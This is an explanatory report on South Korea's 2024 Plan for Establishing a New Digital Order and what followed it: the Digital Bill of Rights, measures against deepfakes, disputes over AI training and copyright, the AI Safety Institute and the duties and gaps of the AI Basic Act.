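# South Korea's 2024 Plan for Establishing a New Digital Order

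## What is the plan, and where did it come from?

The Plan for Establishing a New Digital Order (새로운 디지털 질서 정립 추진계획) is a South Korean government work programme on artificial intelligence and digital rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which led the work, reported it to the Cabinet on 21 May 2024 as a joint plan of the government's ministries. Its 20 policy tasks are meant to deal with 52 issues that the spread of digital technology had raised or soon would. The issues range from deepfakes (images, video or sound made with AI to seem real) to bosses who message their staff at night. Eight of the tasks are priorities, which the government promised to manage closely so that the public would see results.

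The plan is not a law, so it gives citizens no rights they could enforce in court and puts no duties on companies. Where a task needed legal force, the ministries had to get a bill through the National Assembly, so a good part of the plan was a promise to propose legislation. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to establish AI copyright system by year-end*, the government intended to amend the Medical Service Act to allow telemedicine, and to enact or amend other laws to require watermarks on AI-generated content.

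The 2024 plan is easy to confuse with one from May 2023 that has almost the same name. In the earlier plan, the government announced that it would write a charter of digital rights. The government then wrote the charter, and its 2024 plan set out how ministries would act on it.

### From a speech in New York to a charter

The idea came from President Yoon Suk Yeol. In a speech in New York in September 2022, he argued that digital change was affecting politics, the economy, society and culture, and that protecting universal values would require a new kind of digital order. At Davos in January 2023, he promised that South Korea would draw up a Digital Bill of Rights. The ministry recounts this history in its official guide to the charter, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2024), whose forewords are dated December 2023.

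The government calls the change Yoon had in mind "digital deepening". Officials describe it as the last of three stages, in which digital technology works alongside people instead of only assisting them. In their office example, people first used the technology to look things up in a database, then to meet by video, and now ChatGPT writes documents. In their car example, satellite navigation came first, then driver assistance, and cars that need no driver are expected to follow.

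On 3 May 2023 the ministry announced the 2023 plan, which it had reported to a Cabinet meeting under Yoon. As Asia Business Daily reported in *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized... Government to Establish Digital Bill of Rights*, the government committed itself to an online forum for public debate by August, a charter by September, and a yearly check on how ministries were coping with digital deepening. The issues it named included copyright in the data that developers use to train AI, deepfake news and the scope of telemedicine, all of which became priority tasks a year later. It also named a tax on robots that replace workers and liability for accidents with self-driving cars, but neither was among the final eight priority tasks.

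A consultative body of academics, industry and consumer groups already existed when the newspaper reported that the government would form one. It first met in March 2023, chaired by Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, and its members included associations of older people, disabled people and consumers. It met four times before the charter came out. Members discussed the meaning of digital deepening in March, compared foreign charters in May and discussed a draft on 11 July. Three public research institutes had reviewed foreign norms and studies of long-term trends to prepare the draft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting*. The ministry also held a total of 14 consultation meetings in the field, with guests including students, start-ups, large companies and university presidents. At the body's last meeting, in September, members praised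 the range of voices in the text but asked for further talks to tie it to actual policy.

Yoon presented five principles at New York University on 21 September 2023, and four days later the government published the Digital Bill of Rights. Its formal title is the Charter on the Values and Principles of a Digital Society of Shared Prosperity. It has a preamble and 28 articles in six chapters. Chapter 1 gives one article to each principle:

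- freedom and rights
- fair access and equal opportunity
- safety and trust
- digital innovation
- the welfare of humanity

The remaining 23 articles develop the principles, and some would require much more than others. Article 10 is fairly definite, saying that people may demand a non-digital alternative in public services. Article 11 covers rest away from digital connection. Article 24 calls for government support of innovation in various forms, which almost any government would probably provide.

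The obvious objection to the charter is that it is not legally binding, as Lee Jae-lim noted in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*. Lee reported that Vice Minister Park Yun-kyu, replying for the ministry, hoped it would guide lawmakers and companies much as the constitution guides the courts. The comparison is weak because South Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that breaches the constitution, but no court can strike one down for breaching the charter.

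Park had given a better answer at the launch. Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* reports that he promised follow-up laws, including an AI act and a digital inclusion act, and support for other ministries revising their own rules. Yoon told the Cabinet that every ministry should base its AI and digital policies on the charter, but it was unclear who would enforce this. On the idea of a "control tower" above the ministries, Park said, "There are no concrete discussions yet."

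### The 2023 diagnosis

The follow-up began on 30 October 2023, when the ministry announced that it had brought 24 ministries together. It presented about 90 issues that had come up during preparation of the charter. According to *Discussion on Establishing a 'New Digital Order' Gains Momentum* in Asia Business Daily, each ministry agreed to add issues from its own field and report what it was already doing about them. Together they would then write a government-wide plan, with urgent matters as short-term tasks and those needing public debate or research as medium- or long-term tasks.

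Between 1 November and 29 December 2023, 26 ministries and agencies took part in a stocktaking that the government calls the diagnosis. Its results fill the second half of the guide.

Researchers started from four trends: the spread of online platforms, the automation of work, increasingly personalised services, and the merging of virtual and physical life. From each trend they derived changes, and from each change a policy issue. Automation, for example, leads to generative AI at work, which raises the question of how to redesign job training. The ministries then added issues they were already working on. The result was 52 issues, which the ministry sorted into 17 groups by subject. The number had fallen from about 90, most likely because officials merged overlapping issues.

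The group on rules for AI in particular fields has seven issues (classrooms, finance, hiring, the military, cars, ships and medical devices), while the one on opening up data has two. Each group includes the related charter articles, the reasons for discussing it, what ministries had done so far and a short conclusion. Many also include examples from abroad.

The measures in the guide leave some of its issues unresolved. The ministry asks whether heirs can inherit a dead person's accounts and posts, and notes that South Korea has no specific law on this, but lists no measure by any ministry to address it. It also points out that AI software may not count as a product under the Product Liability Act, so someone injured by a faulty system could struggle to claim damages. The measures in that group are ethics standards, guidelines, voluntary certification and a right to refuse or question automated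 decisions, none of which settles whether AI software is a product. According to a note at the front, nothing in the guide sets any ministry's policy. The guide is useful for identifying problems but contains almost no commitments, which is presumably why a plan had to follow.

### What the public thought

As part of the diagnosis, Gallup Korea surveyed 2,200 people aged 15 and over online between 16 November and 13 December 2023, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Nearly all respondents (93.1%) felt that digital technology was spreading through daily life. Just over half (52.6%) thought their own digital rights were not safe, while 47.4% thought they were.

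The charter was two months old, and only 18.2% of respondents said they knew of it. Another 51.0% had just heard of it, and 30.8% had not heard of it. But 94.3% said it was important to put the charter into practice. Because so few respondents knew the charter, that figure probably reflects approval of digital rights in general more than of its 28 articles.

People ranked the issues very differently depending on how Gallup asked about them. Asked to pick the issues that worried them most, they chose the rights of platform workers first (43.3%), followed by the use of copyrighted works to develop AI (39.7%) and copyright in what AI produces (37.9%). Asked which issues they noticed in their own lives, they ranked access to self-service kiosks first (83.8%), then deepfake news (79.4%). Asked how important it was to deal with each issue, they ranked digital disasters and cyber threats first (88.1%),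 just ahead of liability for self-driving cars (88.0%). The breakdown by age and occupation printed under the first ranking cannot be right, because it repeats the previous page's figures on internet access.

The phrase "shared prosperity" in the charter's title came from a separate poll. A group of learned societies and research institutes had been studying long-term digital trends since 2021. It described four possible futures, based on whether society pursues innovation or stability and whether the benefits go to many people or few. The future that combined innovation with wide benefits was called the "digital shared prosperity society", and 62.3% of the public chose it as the one they wanted for the country. Another 27.4% chose a society that puts safety and equality before innovation.

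The remaining tenth or so chose one of the two futures in which a few people take the gains. This is no surprise, since the researchers had called them a winner-takes-all society and a society that preserves vested interests. The split between the two attractive options is more informative, with the public preferring innovation to caution by more than two to one.

### From 52 issues to eight priority tasks

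The ministry announced in the guide that the government would develop its policies on these issues into a plan for a new digital order. Five months later, the ministry reported a plan that addressed 52 issues. These are almost certainly the same issues as in the guide, or nearly so, but the newspapers that covered the plan did not print its list.

Press reports are also the source for the priority tasks. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Establish AI Copyright Norms... Digital Order Master Plan Unveiled* and The Korea Times together identify all eight, but not the other twelve tasks. They report one firm deadline, the end of 2024 for the copyright reform, and do not name a lead ministry for each task. The diagnosis gives some idea of who would have to do the work, so the table below matches each priority task by subject to the nearest group of issues. This matching is not the government's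 own.

| Priority task | Nearest group in the 2023 diagnosis | Charter articles | Bodies with measures in that group at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, trust and ethics | AI safety and reliability | 8, 9, 17, 18 | Ministry of Science and ICT; Korea Communications Commission; Personal Information Protection Commission |
| Deepfake news | Healthy digital environment | 7, 8, 18, 20 | Korea Communications Commission, for fake news |
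| AI copyright | Digital assets | 13 | Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, for copyright |
| Telemedicine | Innovation and social conflict | 22–25 | Ministry of Health and Welfare, for telemedicine |
| Digital disasters, cyber threats and crime | Disasters and cyber threats | 18 | Ministry of Science and ICT; Ministry of the Interior and Safety |
| Digital accessibility and alternatives | Access to digital services | 6, 10 | Ministry of Science and ICT; Ministry of Health and Welfare; Ministry of the Interior and Safety; Korea Communications Commission |
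| Right to disconnect | Labour rights | 11 | Ministry of Employment and Labor, for telework and platform workers only |
| Right to be forgotten | Personal data and privacy | 9, 19 | Personal Information Protection Commission, for minors |

The government chose eight priority tasks from 52 issues, after ministries agreed in October 2023 to rank issues by urgency and impact. Public opinion may have influenced the choice, since deepfakes, kiosks and cyber threats all made the list and had scored high for both public awareness and the perceived importance of a response. But it cannot have decided the choice alone, because the right to be forgotten scored low on both measures and still became a priority task. Liability for self-driving cars was left out despite ranking second in importance, as were platform workers, the public's top worry in Gallup's polling. The government may have preferred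 tasks that could show results soon. By the end of 2023, for instance, it was already running a pilot scheme for telemedicine and another that helped children and teenagers get old posts deleted.

AI copyright shows how the government handled one issue throughout the process. It was among the government's examples in the 2023 plan, but the charter does not explicitly address it. Article 13 says that "digital assets" people build up through investment and effort should have proper protection, and that their owners should be able to trade them under fair and free contracts. At the launch, Park said that AI-created works were "a different issue from the Digital Bill of Rights" and that the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism was looking into them.

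Three months later the ministry had changed its approach. Its guide explains Article 13 with the case of an American author who tried to register the copyright in a comic with pictures made by the image generator Midjourney. Its diagnosis places AI copyright under digital assets, next to trade in data and digital inheritance, and describes the dispute over a bill for a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works to train AI without the owners' consent. Associations of webtoon makers and online newspapers opposed the bill. The only measures offered were a working group at the culture ministry and a handbook on generative AI and copyright. In May 2024 the issue became a priority task, with a promise to prepare changes to the copyright system by the end of the year. The charter article had done little to make it a priority. The article is so general that it would support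 an author who wants payment about as well as a company that wants to protect its collected data, and the culture ministry was left to settle that conflict under the priority task.

The first reactions to the plan came mostly from the people who made it. The plan came out on the day the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, opened, and Asia Business Daily read the timing as a sign that the government wanted to lead the writing of global rules. Minister Lee Jong-ho promised that his ministry would go beyond planning and produce "tangible results that the public can feel". Neither newspaper quoted anyone from outside the government.

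### After Yoon

The ministry intended to carry out the diagnosis every year. The 2023 round was a trial, and a 2024 round was supposed to look for new issues and follow developments abroad. It is unclear whether the 2024 round took place.

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. When the ministry presented its 2025 work plan on 13 January, it had a new minister, Yoo Sang-im, and reported to an acting president, Choi Sang-mok. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025.

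The law firm Shin & Kim summarised that work plan in *과학기술정보통신부, 2025년 업무계획 발표* (2025). The plan's three headings were growth through science and digital technology, reform of research and development, and support for the everyday economy. It still included watermarks for deepfakes, along with safety standards for high-impact AI (systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights). Both subjects had belonged to the digital order, but the ministry now presented them as follow-up to the AI Basic Act, the general law on AI that the National Assembly had passed in December 2024.

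Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election of June 2025, and his government organised its policy around AI. In September it launched a National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), whose *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) is the national action plan for 2026 to 2028. The aim is to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The plan has three pillars and twelve strategic areas, and none of their titles mentions the Digital Bill of Rights or the new digital order. The closest are "AI regulatory innovation" and "AI basic society", the second of which partly reflects the charter's concern with sharing the benefits. The new government also answered the question that Park could not answer in 2023, by giving each ministry a chief AI officer of vice-ministerial rank and having these officers meet under a senior presidential secretary.

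It is unclear whether anyone formally closed the 2024 plan. It seems to have lapsed as a named programme when the president who wanted it left office, and each task then depended on the ministry in charge and on whatever bill that ministry could get passed.

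## What did the plan promise on deepfakes and AI copyright, and what followed?

The plan made both deepfakes and AI copyright priority tasks, but the government got much further on deepfakes. By January 2026 South Korea had banned deepfakes in election campaigns, increased penalties for sexual deepfakes and required companies to label AI-generated content. The government had promised a copyright reform by the end of 2024, but in December 2026 it still relied on non-binding guidance for AI training.

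### Four measures against deepfakes

The Korea Times reported that the government made four promises on deepfakes. It would require watermarks on AI-generated content. It would monitor election campaigns for deepfakes through portals and social media companies, and have suspect material removed quickly. It would also promote detection technology and automate requests to delete deepfakes.

Officials presented these measures as a response to fake news, but the figures that showed a growing problem were for sexual deepfakes. Regulators requested the removal of 1,913 in 2021 and 3,046 in the first eight months of 2023, or from about 160 a month to about 380. Some of that increase may have occurred because victims reported more and regulators searched more.

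A watermark can stop a voter from believing a deepfake of a politician, but it does little for victims of sexual deepfakes, who are humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake. Of the four promises, only detection and faster deletion offered these victims much.

### Elections and the free-speech objection

The election promise built on an existing law. Since 29 January 2024, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act has barred anyone from making, editing or spreading realistic AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even if the material is labelled as artificial. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it. Breaking the 90-day ban can bring up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won.

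The National Election Commission found 129 breaches between 29 January and 16 February 2024, ahead of that April's general election. The plan came out six weeks after the vote, so the monitoring it promised applied to later elections. A 90-day ban before the local elections of 3 June 2026 began on 5 March.

Critics of such rules usually object that they catch satire as well as deception. A February 2024 case over a 46-second video shows why people worried. The video seemed to show President Yoon calling his own government incompetent and corrupt, though its maker had titled it as an imagined confession. The Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviewed online content, had it blocked, and the police investigated. Critics said it was plainly satire. The presidential office replied that people were sharing copies without the label "imagined".

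The concern about labels is fair, but it would justify removing almost any political parody, since anyone can crop out a title. The video was also edited from a real speech by Yoon and apparently involved no AI, so a rule aimed at deepfakes was a poor fit.

Critics raised the objection again, on a larger scale, in December 2025, when the National Assembly amended the Information and Communications Network Act, the main law on online communications. The amendment lets courts award up to five times the actual damage against large news outlets and online channels that knowingly spread false or manipulated information. It was due to apply from July 2026 and covers false information of any kind, including deepfakes. Journalists' groups feared that powerful people would use it to threaten reporters. Supporters in the ruling party answered that it requires intent to cause harm, exempts satire and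 parody, and allows courts to dismiss suits meant to silence critics. These safeguards should help at trial, but the size of the possible award may still deter outlets from publishing.

### The sexual deepfake cases of 2024

In August 2024, three months after the plan, South Koreans learned that users of Telegram chat rooms had been swapping fake sexual images of students, teachers and soldiers. At a public forum on 28 August, the ministry said that it would write a watermark requirement into the AI Basic Act as a countermeasure, and that research on detecting and blocking deepfakes would continue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*.

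The National Assembly responded with criminal law, which was probably the more useful response. On 26 September it amended the special act on sexual crimes. Until then, prosecutors had to prove that whoever made a sexual deepfake meant to distribute it. The amendment removed that requirement and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch such material, with up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. None of this was among the four promises, but it applied to the people who made and watched the images, which a watermark rule for companies would not have done.

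### The labelling duty

The watermark promise became Article 31 of the AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026. A company that offers a product based on generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI and mark what it generates. The mark on ordinary output can be machine-readable if the company also informs the user at least once in words or sound. For realistic fakes, the company must use a notice or label that people can clearly recognise. If the output is a work of art or other creative expression, the company may place the label where it does not spoil the work.

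The duty covers businesses that develop AI or provide services with it, but not a person who makes a fake with someone else's tool and posts it, even if that person removes the label first. This is a serious gap in a measure against deepfakes, because the people most determined to deceive are the most likely to remove a label or choose a tool that never adds one.

The penalties are light too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the ministry can impose a fine directly only if a company fails to give the advance notice. If the output isn't marked, the ministry must first order the company to fix this, and can fine it only for ignoring the order. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The duty was still in that period in December 2026 and had no practical force, according to the patent attorney 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '꿈꾸던 어른이 되었나요?'*.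 The government kept its promise in the sense that the law exists, but it is too early to tell whether the law works.

Responsibility for detection has moved partly to the National Intelligence Service. In its national AI action plan of February 2026, the 국가인공지능전략위원회 asked the service to plan by the middle of the year how to improve deepfake detection technology, and to prepare by the end of the year a strategy for a platform that detects and blocks AI-based threats. Nearly two years after the original promise, these are deadlines for writing plans. It is less clear what became of the automated deletion requests.

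### Who pays for training data?

The copyright task involved two disputes. The first is whether a developer may copy books, news, pictures and songs to train an AI system without asking or paying. The second is whether anyone owns what the system produces.

The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism had been working on both since 24 February 2023, when it launched a working group on AI and copyright. Officials said then that the group would look at whether AI developers may use human works without permission, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism Takes Proactive Measures Against Copyright Disputes*. By May 2024, according to Asia Business Daily, the group had also discussed whether developers should disclose lists of their training data, how to mark and register AI outputs, and how to judge whether an output infringes an older work. It had produced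 research on fair payment for training data, and the government planned to use that research in its reform.

The most direct solution proposed was the text and data mining exception. A January 2021 bill to rewrite the Copyright Act limited the exception to people who had lawful access to the works and were not copying them in order to enjoy them. The exception appeals to AI companies because it would give them more certainty. Without one, they have to rely on Article 35-5, the Act's general fair use rule, which courts apply case by case after the copying has happened. For the bill's opponents, the exception would mean losing the right to refuse such copying, and with it most of their power to negotiate a price.

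The bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, eight days after the government presented its plan, so the promised reform would have needed a new bill. Newspapers differed on how much the government had promised. The Korea Times wrote that the government would reform the system by the end of the year, while Asia Business Daily wrote that it would prepare measures for doing so, including changes to the Copyright Act. The stronger promise was broken, since no such amendment followed in 2024. The weaker one seems to have fared little better, because in February 2026 the action plan still called for the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism to draw up a legal reform on AI training.

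### Guidance and lawsuits

Creators and companies got guidance. *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록…정부, 제도 개선 추진* (이, 2026) reported that the working group ran for three years and that the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism published guides on registering copyright, preventing disputes and fair use. The guides on registration and disputes came out in June 2025. The fair-use guide was still in preparation when the committee finished its action plan. The committee expected that, even with the guide, companies would still be unable to judge in advance whether their AI training was lawful and would still risk being sued. This is hard to dispute, since a guide does not bind a court.

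In January 2025 South Korea's three main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued the internet company Naver for using their news to train its language models without permission.

Foreign courts have not given South Korea a clear model. At a copyright forum in Seoul in November 2026, Steven Tepp, a former lawyer at the US Copyright Office, described two American rulings from 2025. In a case against the AI company Anthropic, the court held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but acquiring pirated copies was infringement. In a case against Meta, the court took seriously the concern that AI could flood the market and reduce writers' incomes, but ruled for Meta because the writers had not presented enough evidence of harm.

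A ruling more directly relevant to the South Korean debate came in July 2026, when, as 권 recounts, a Munich court found the AI music company Suno liable for infringement because its model had memorised existing songs and could reproduce something similar. The court held that the text and data mining exception did not excuse this. So even if the 2021 bill had passed, South Korean courts might well have faced the same argument over memorised works.

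### Use first, pay later

The action plan of February 2026 divided works by whether they already had a market. The government would encourage ordinary licensing for news, books, broadcasts and other works with a market, which often have a body that collects fees for the owners. Owners of works without a market could mark them as closed to AI training. If an owner did not refuse, or nobody could identify the owner, companies could train on the work as long as they had lawful access and were open about their data, an arrangement the committee called "use first, compensate later".

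It also called for special treatment for AI that serves the public interest, such as the foundation models (large general-purpose models) that South Korea is building to avoid depending on foreign ones. The ministry was to prepare an amendment to the AI Basic Act, or a separate AI law, so that developers of such AI could use copyrighted works in line with the purpose of fair use.

The committee accepted much of the AI companies' case. It argued that seeking consent from each owner takes time and money, and that smaller companies would struggle to get good data. Associations of newspapers, broadcasters and creators had protested against an earlier draft, objecting that companies would use their work before agreeing on a price. The final version limits this to works without a market, which probably suits newspapers better than photographers. Tepp said at the Seoul forum that large AI companies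 already sign contracts with publishers, while individual writers, photographers and composers have little chance of being paid. Under the action plan, these individuals would also have to know about the opt-out and use it in time.

The committee set a deadline of the third quarter of 2026 for a bill to amend the Copyright Act, to follow "sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators. That condition may explain some of the delay, since it gives each side a reason to hold out. In November the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism still described its work on the law as research and review. On 6 November the committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, except in defence, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). This makes a separate AI law for the public-interest models less likely.

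The tools for licensing are closer to ready, though also late. The action plan called for standard contracts on AI training by the third quarter. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism released two drafts on 23 November, one for licensing a work and one for transferring the copyright, and called a public hearing for three days later. *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최* (이, 2026) reported that the ministry aims to issue the final versions by the end of the year. The ministry also plans to open a platform by then, starting with writing and music, where developers can look up who owns a work, on what terms they can license it and whether the owner objects to training. If the platform works, it would weaken the companies' argument that asking permission is impractical, at least for the works it lists.

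### Who owns what AI makes?

There is more agreement on outputs. The Korea Copyright Commission, the public body that registers copyright, says registration depends on whether a person contributed creatively, according to 최 (2026), in *[사례로 보는 저작권]〈1〉AI가 만든 콘텐츠도 내 창작물로 등록할 수 있을까?*. Protection covers only the human part, so anything AI generates on its own gets none. In August 2026 the Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects royalties for songwriters, adopted a similar rule for songs, according to 이데일리's *AI 작곡도 저작권 인정받는다…음저협, 첫 등록 기준 마련* (2026).

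It is hard to tell the parts apart, and applicants do not have to say whether they used AI. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism wants to change the regulations to require them to disclose any use of AI and where they used it, though this will help only if they are honest. It aims to finish the change, along with a revised guide, by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The rule also leaves open what happens to people whose performances AI can imitate. The programme for a Korea Copyright Commission seminar on 20 November 2026 included a proposal from Park Yu-seon, a professor at Kangwon National University, for a new right over digital replicas. This right would join the "neighbouring rights", which protect performers and record producers instead of authors. 이 (2026), in *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의*, reported Park's concern that synthetic performances, including deepfakes, could take work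 from the actors and singers they copy.

Music that falls outside the rule on human authorship can still make money, as a later hit showed. On 29 November 2026, a song by the AI project 머무르 (Meomureu) took first place on a terrestrial television music show. A person wrote the words, but generative AI produced the melody and the voice. The song scored zero for album sales, social media and live votes, and won on streaming and downloads alone.

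The song earns no songwriting royalties because it is not registered with the music copyright association, but its producers still get paid for the recording. 권 explains that a record producer's right rewards the investment in recording sounds and does not depend on creativity, so the recording can earn money even if nobody counts as the tune's author.

On 4 December the association's president made a song with Suno in front of an audience at the National Assembly and asked whether this was creation. A bill to settle when AI-assisted works deserve copyright, already nicknamed the Meomureu Act, is supposed to follow. 권 warns against a bill that simply admits songs to the royalty system once someone proves a human contribution. Royalties come out of a limited pool, so AI songs with a few edited lines could reduce what human songwriters receive. The makers of those songs might also gain less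 than they expect, because if AI wrote the melody that made a song popular, a rival could probably record the same melody and the registered owner would have little basis for stopping it.

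## What did the plan do for AI safety, and did it lead to the AI Basic Act?

By the end of 2024, seven months after the plan, South Korea had a public institute for AI safety and a general law on AI. Legislators had been working on an AI law since 2020, though, and the Assembly would almost certainly have passed one without the plan.

### Ethics standards and an unfinished bill

Newspapers reported the title of the priority task, "AI technology safety, trust and ethics", but no measures under it. The title closely resembles that of an earlier government programme. OECD's *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how that programme supported companies' voluntary commitment to ethics and trust.

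The government relied mostly on that voluntary approach. The ministry had issued ethics standards in December 2020 and checklists and a developers' handbook in 2022, and certification was optional. The main binding protection, the right to refuse or question automated decisions, took effect only on 15 March 2024.

The ministry's guide to the charter listed three problems with AI safety: bias, the lack of binding rules, and unclear liability for AI products. Its examples of bias were all foreign. Amazon dropped a hiring system in 2018 because it discriminated against applicants, and in 2020 a Dutch court ruled against the legal basis of a system for detecting welfare fraud. In Britain that year, an algorithm that replaced cancelled exams gave poorer pupils lower marks than expected.

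On binding rules, the guide pointed to an AI bill already before the National Assembly. On liability, officials noted that victims struggle to prove what went wrong inside an AI product. They described a European proposal to presume that a manufacturer caused the harm if it refused to disclose evidence. The European Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025. The guide concluded that South Korea should make AI safer without holding back its own AI industry.

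### The Seoul summit and the safety institute

The plan's release date had a lot to do with diplomacy. On 21 May 2024, South Korea and the United Kingdom opened the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the previous November. The ministry openly linked the plan's release to the Seoul summit, according to Asia Business Daily. The summit would discuss how to share the benefits of AI and what governments and companies should do about safety, and the plan gave South Korea its own programme to bring to those discussions.

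In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon told the other leaders about the Digital Bill of Rights and argued that digital norms had to be global because digital space crosses borders. He wanted the talks to cover innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. The government scheduled a session on protecting digital rights, and The Korea Times reported that the government would work on digital norms with universities including Oxford and British Columbia.

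Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which took up the same three goals of safety, innovation and inclusivity. They also agreed to work towards a network of public AI safety institutes. Sixteen AI companies, including Samsung Electronics and Naver, voluntarily promised to publish the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The charter's influence on these agreements is hard to see, since the declaration has no counterpart to the charter's more specific rights, such as the right to a non-digital alternative.

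The day before the summit, the digital information committee of Minbyun (2024), an association of progressive South Korean lawyers, published a joint statement. It welcomed the talks but urged governments to write robust international rules to protect people's safety and human rights.

The most concrete thing South Korea announced at the summit was its own AI Safety Institute, which Yoon said would connect to those of other countries. Britain, the United States and Japan already had one. 유, 노 and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute also say the government officially committed to the institute at the summit.

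The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of a state-funded electronics research institute. Its staff evaluate AI models, study their risks and represent South Korea in the international network. In 2025 they took part in the network's joint tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The institute is a research body and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It is part of the same push on AI safety as the priority task, but it probably opened so quickly because of the summit more than the task.

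### Four years of bills

A legislator introduced the first AI bill in July 2020, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of* (2026). That December, government ministries published *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap with 30 tasks for reforming AI law and regulation. In February 2023, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee merged seven bills into one and approved it. The approval came three months before the 2023 plan and seven months before the charter.

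The merged bill then stalled. Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to it because it would have let companies release new AI products first and left regulation for later. On 16 April 2024 the ministry was still urging the Assembly to pass the bill, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. Experts at a meeting that day also reviewed the EU's AI Act. The South Korean AI bill and the copyright bill both lapsed at the end of May.

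Legislators began introducing AI bills again almost at once. Ahn Cheol-soo's was the 53rd bill the Assembly received in its new term. By 31 October there were 11 AI bills, which four civil-society groups reviewed in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). Of the first six on their list, three came from Yoon's People Power Party and three from the opposition Democratic Party.

The number of bills eventually reached 19. The science committee merged them and approved the result on 26 November. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1.

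### Did the plan lead to the Act?

There is a case that the plan led to the AI Basic Act. Vice Minister Park had promised an AI act as a follow-up to the charter in September 2023, and Lee reported the next month that the ministry would form a team to propose bills on AI regulation and ethics. The Act covers much of the same ground as the priority task. It also assigns most of its implementation to the ministry, which is what one would expect if the ministry had shaped it.

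The timing suggests that the plan did not lead to the AI Basic Act. The ministry was lobbying for an AI bill a month before it presented the plan. The Assembly already had a bill before the government announced the charter, so legislators had drafted part of what Park was promising.

A simpler explanation for the overlap in content is that the ministry, the legislators and the plan's drafters were all dealing with the same problems and watching the same European law. The Act's most visible predecessor is a bill by Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party, whose title is the Act's title without the word "basic". The Act mentions neither the charter nor the plan, but this is weak evidence against their influence because South Korean statutes rarely cite policy documents.

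The vote is stronger evidence that legislators did not see the Act as part of Yoon's digital order. The Assembly passed it twelve days after impeaching him, with most of the opposition in favour. Legislators would have had little reason to hurry his agenda through that month.

The labelling duty is the most likely exception, since it began as the plan's commitment to watermarks, but the sexual deepfake cases of summer 2024 were probably a stronger influence.

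### What the Act requires

When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the vote, it called the year before the Act took effect in January 2026 a "grace period". This was separate from the later pause on fines. Companies needed the time because the Act left many details to an enforcement decree. The ministry had planned to prepare the subordinate rules in the first half of 2025, according to Shin & Kim, but it did not release a draft decree for formal comment until November, about ten weeks before the Act applied.

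The heaviest duties concern high-impact AI. The category is limited to listed fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils. A company that provides such a system must

- manage its risks
- be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible
- protect users
- have people supervise it
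- keep records of these measures.

Companies have to work out for themselves whether a system is high-impact, but can ask the ministry to confirm it.

The Act has separate rules for very large models. The decree sets the threshold at a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The decree also sets conditions on how advanced and how risky the model is. When the Act took effect, officials said that no model in the world yet met all the conditions for these rules to apply.

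A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in the country. The representative deals with the ministry on matters such as safety reports, and the company is responsible if the representative breaks the rules.

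The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to appoint a representative, but it can fine one for breaching the duties on high-impact AI or large models only if the company then disobeys an order. The maximum fine, as for the labelling duty, is about 20,000 US dollars, which is little to a large developer. The EU's maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

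The grace period on fines also covers these duties. The ministry said it would hold off on investigations during that period too, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act answers the three problems in the 2023 guide unevenly.

| Matter | What the Act does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Treats some hiring and lending systems as high-impact | Companies need only try to assess the effects on people's rights |
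| Binding rules | Sets duties for high-impact AI, large models and generative AI | It bans no use of AI, and certification is still voluntary |
| Liability | Nothing | Whether AI software is a "product", and how victims can prove their case |
| Safety institute | Gives the institute a basis in law | The institute has no power to block a model |

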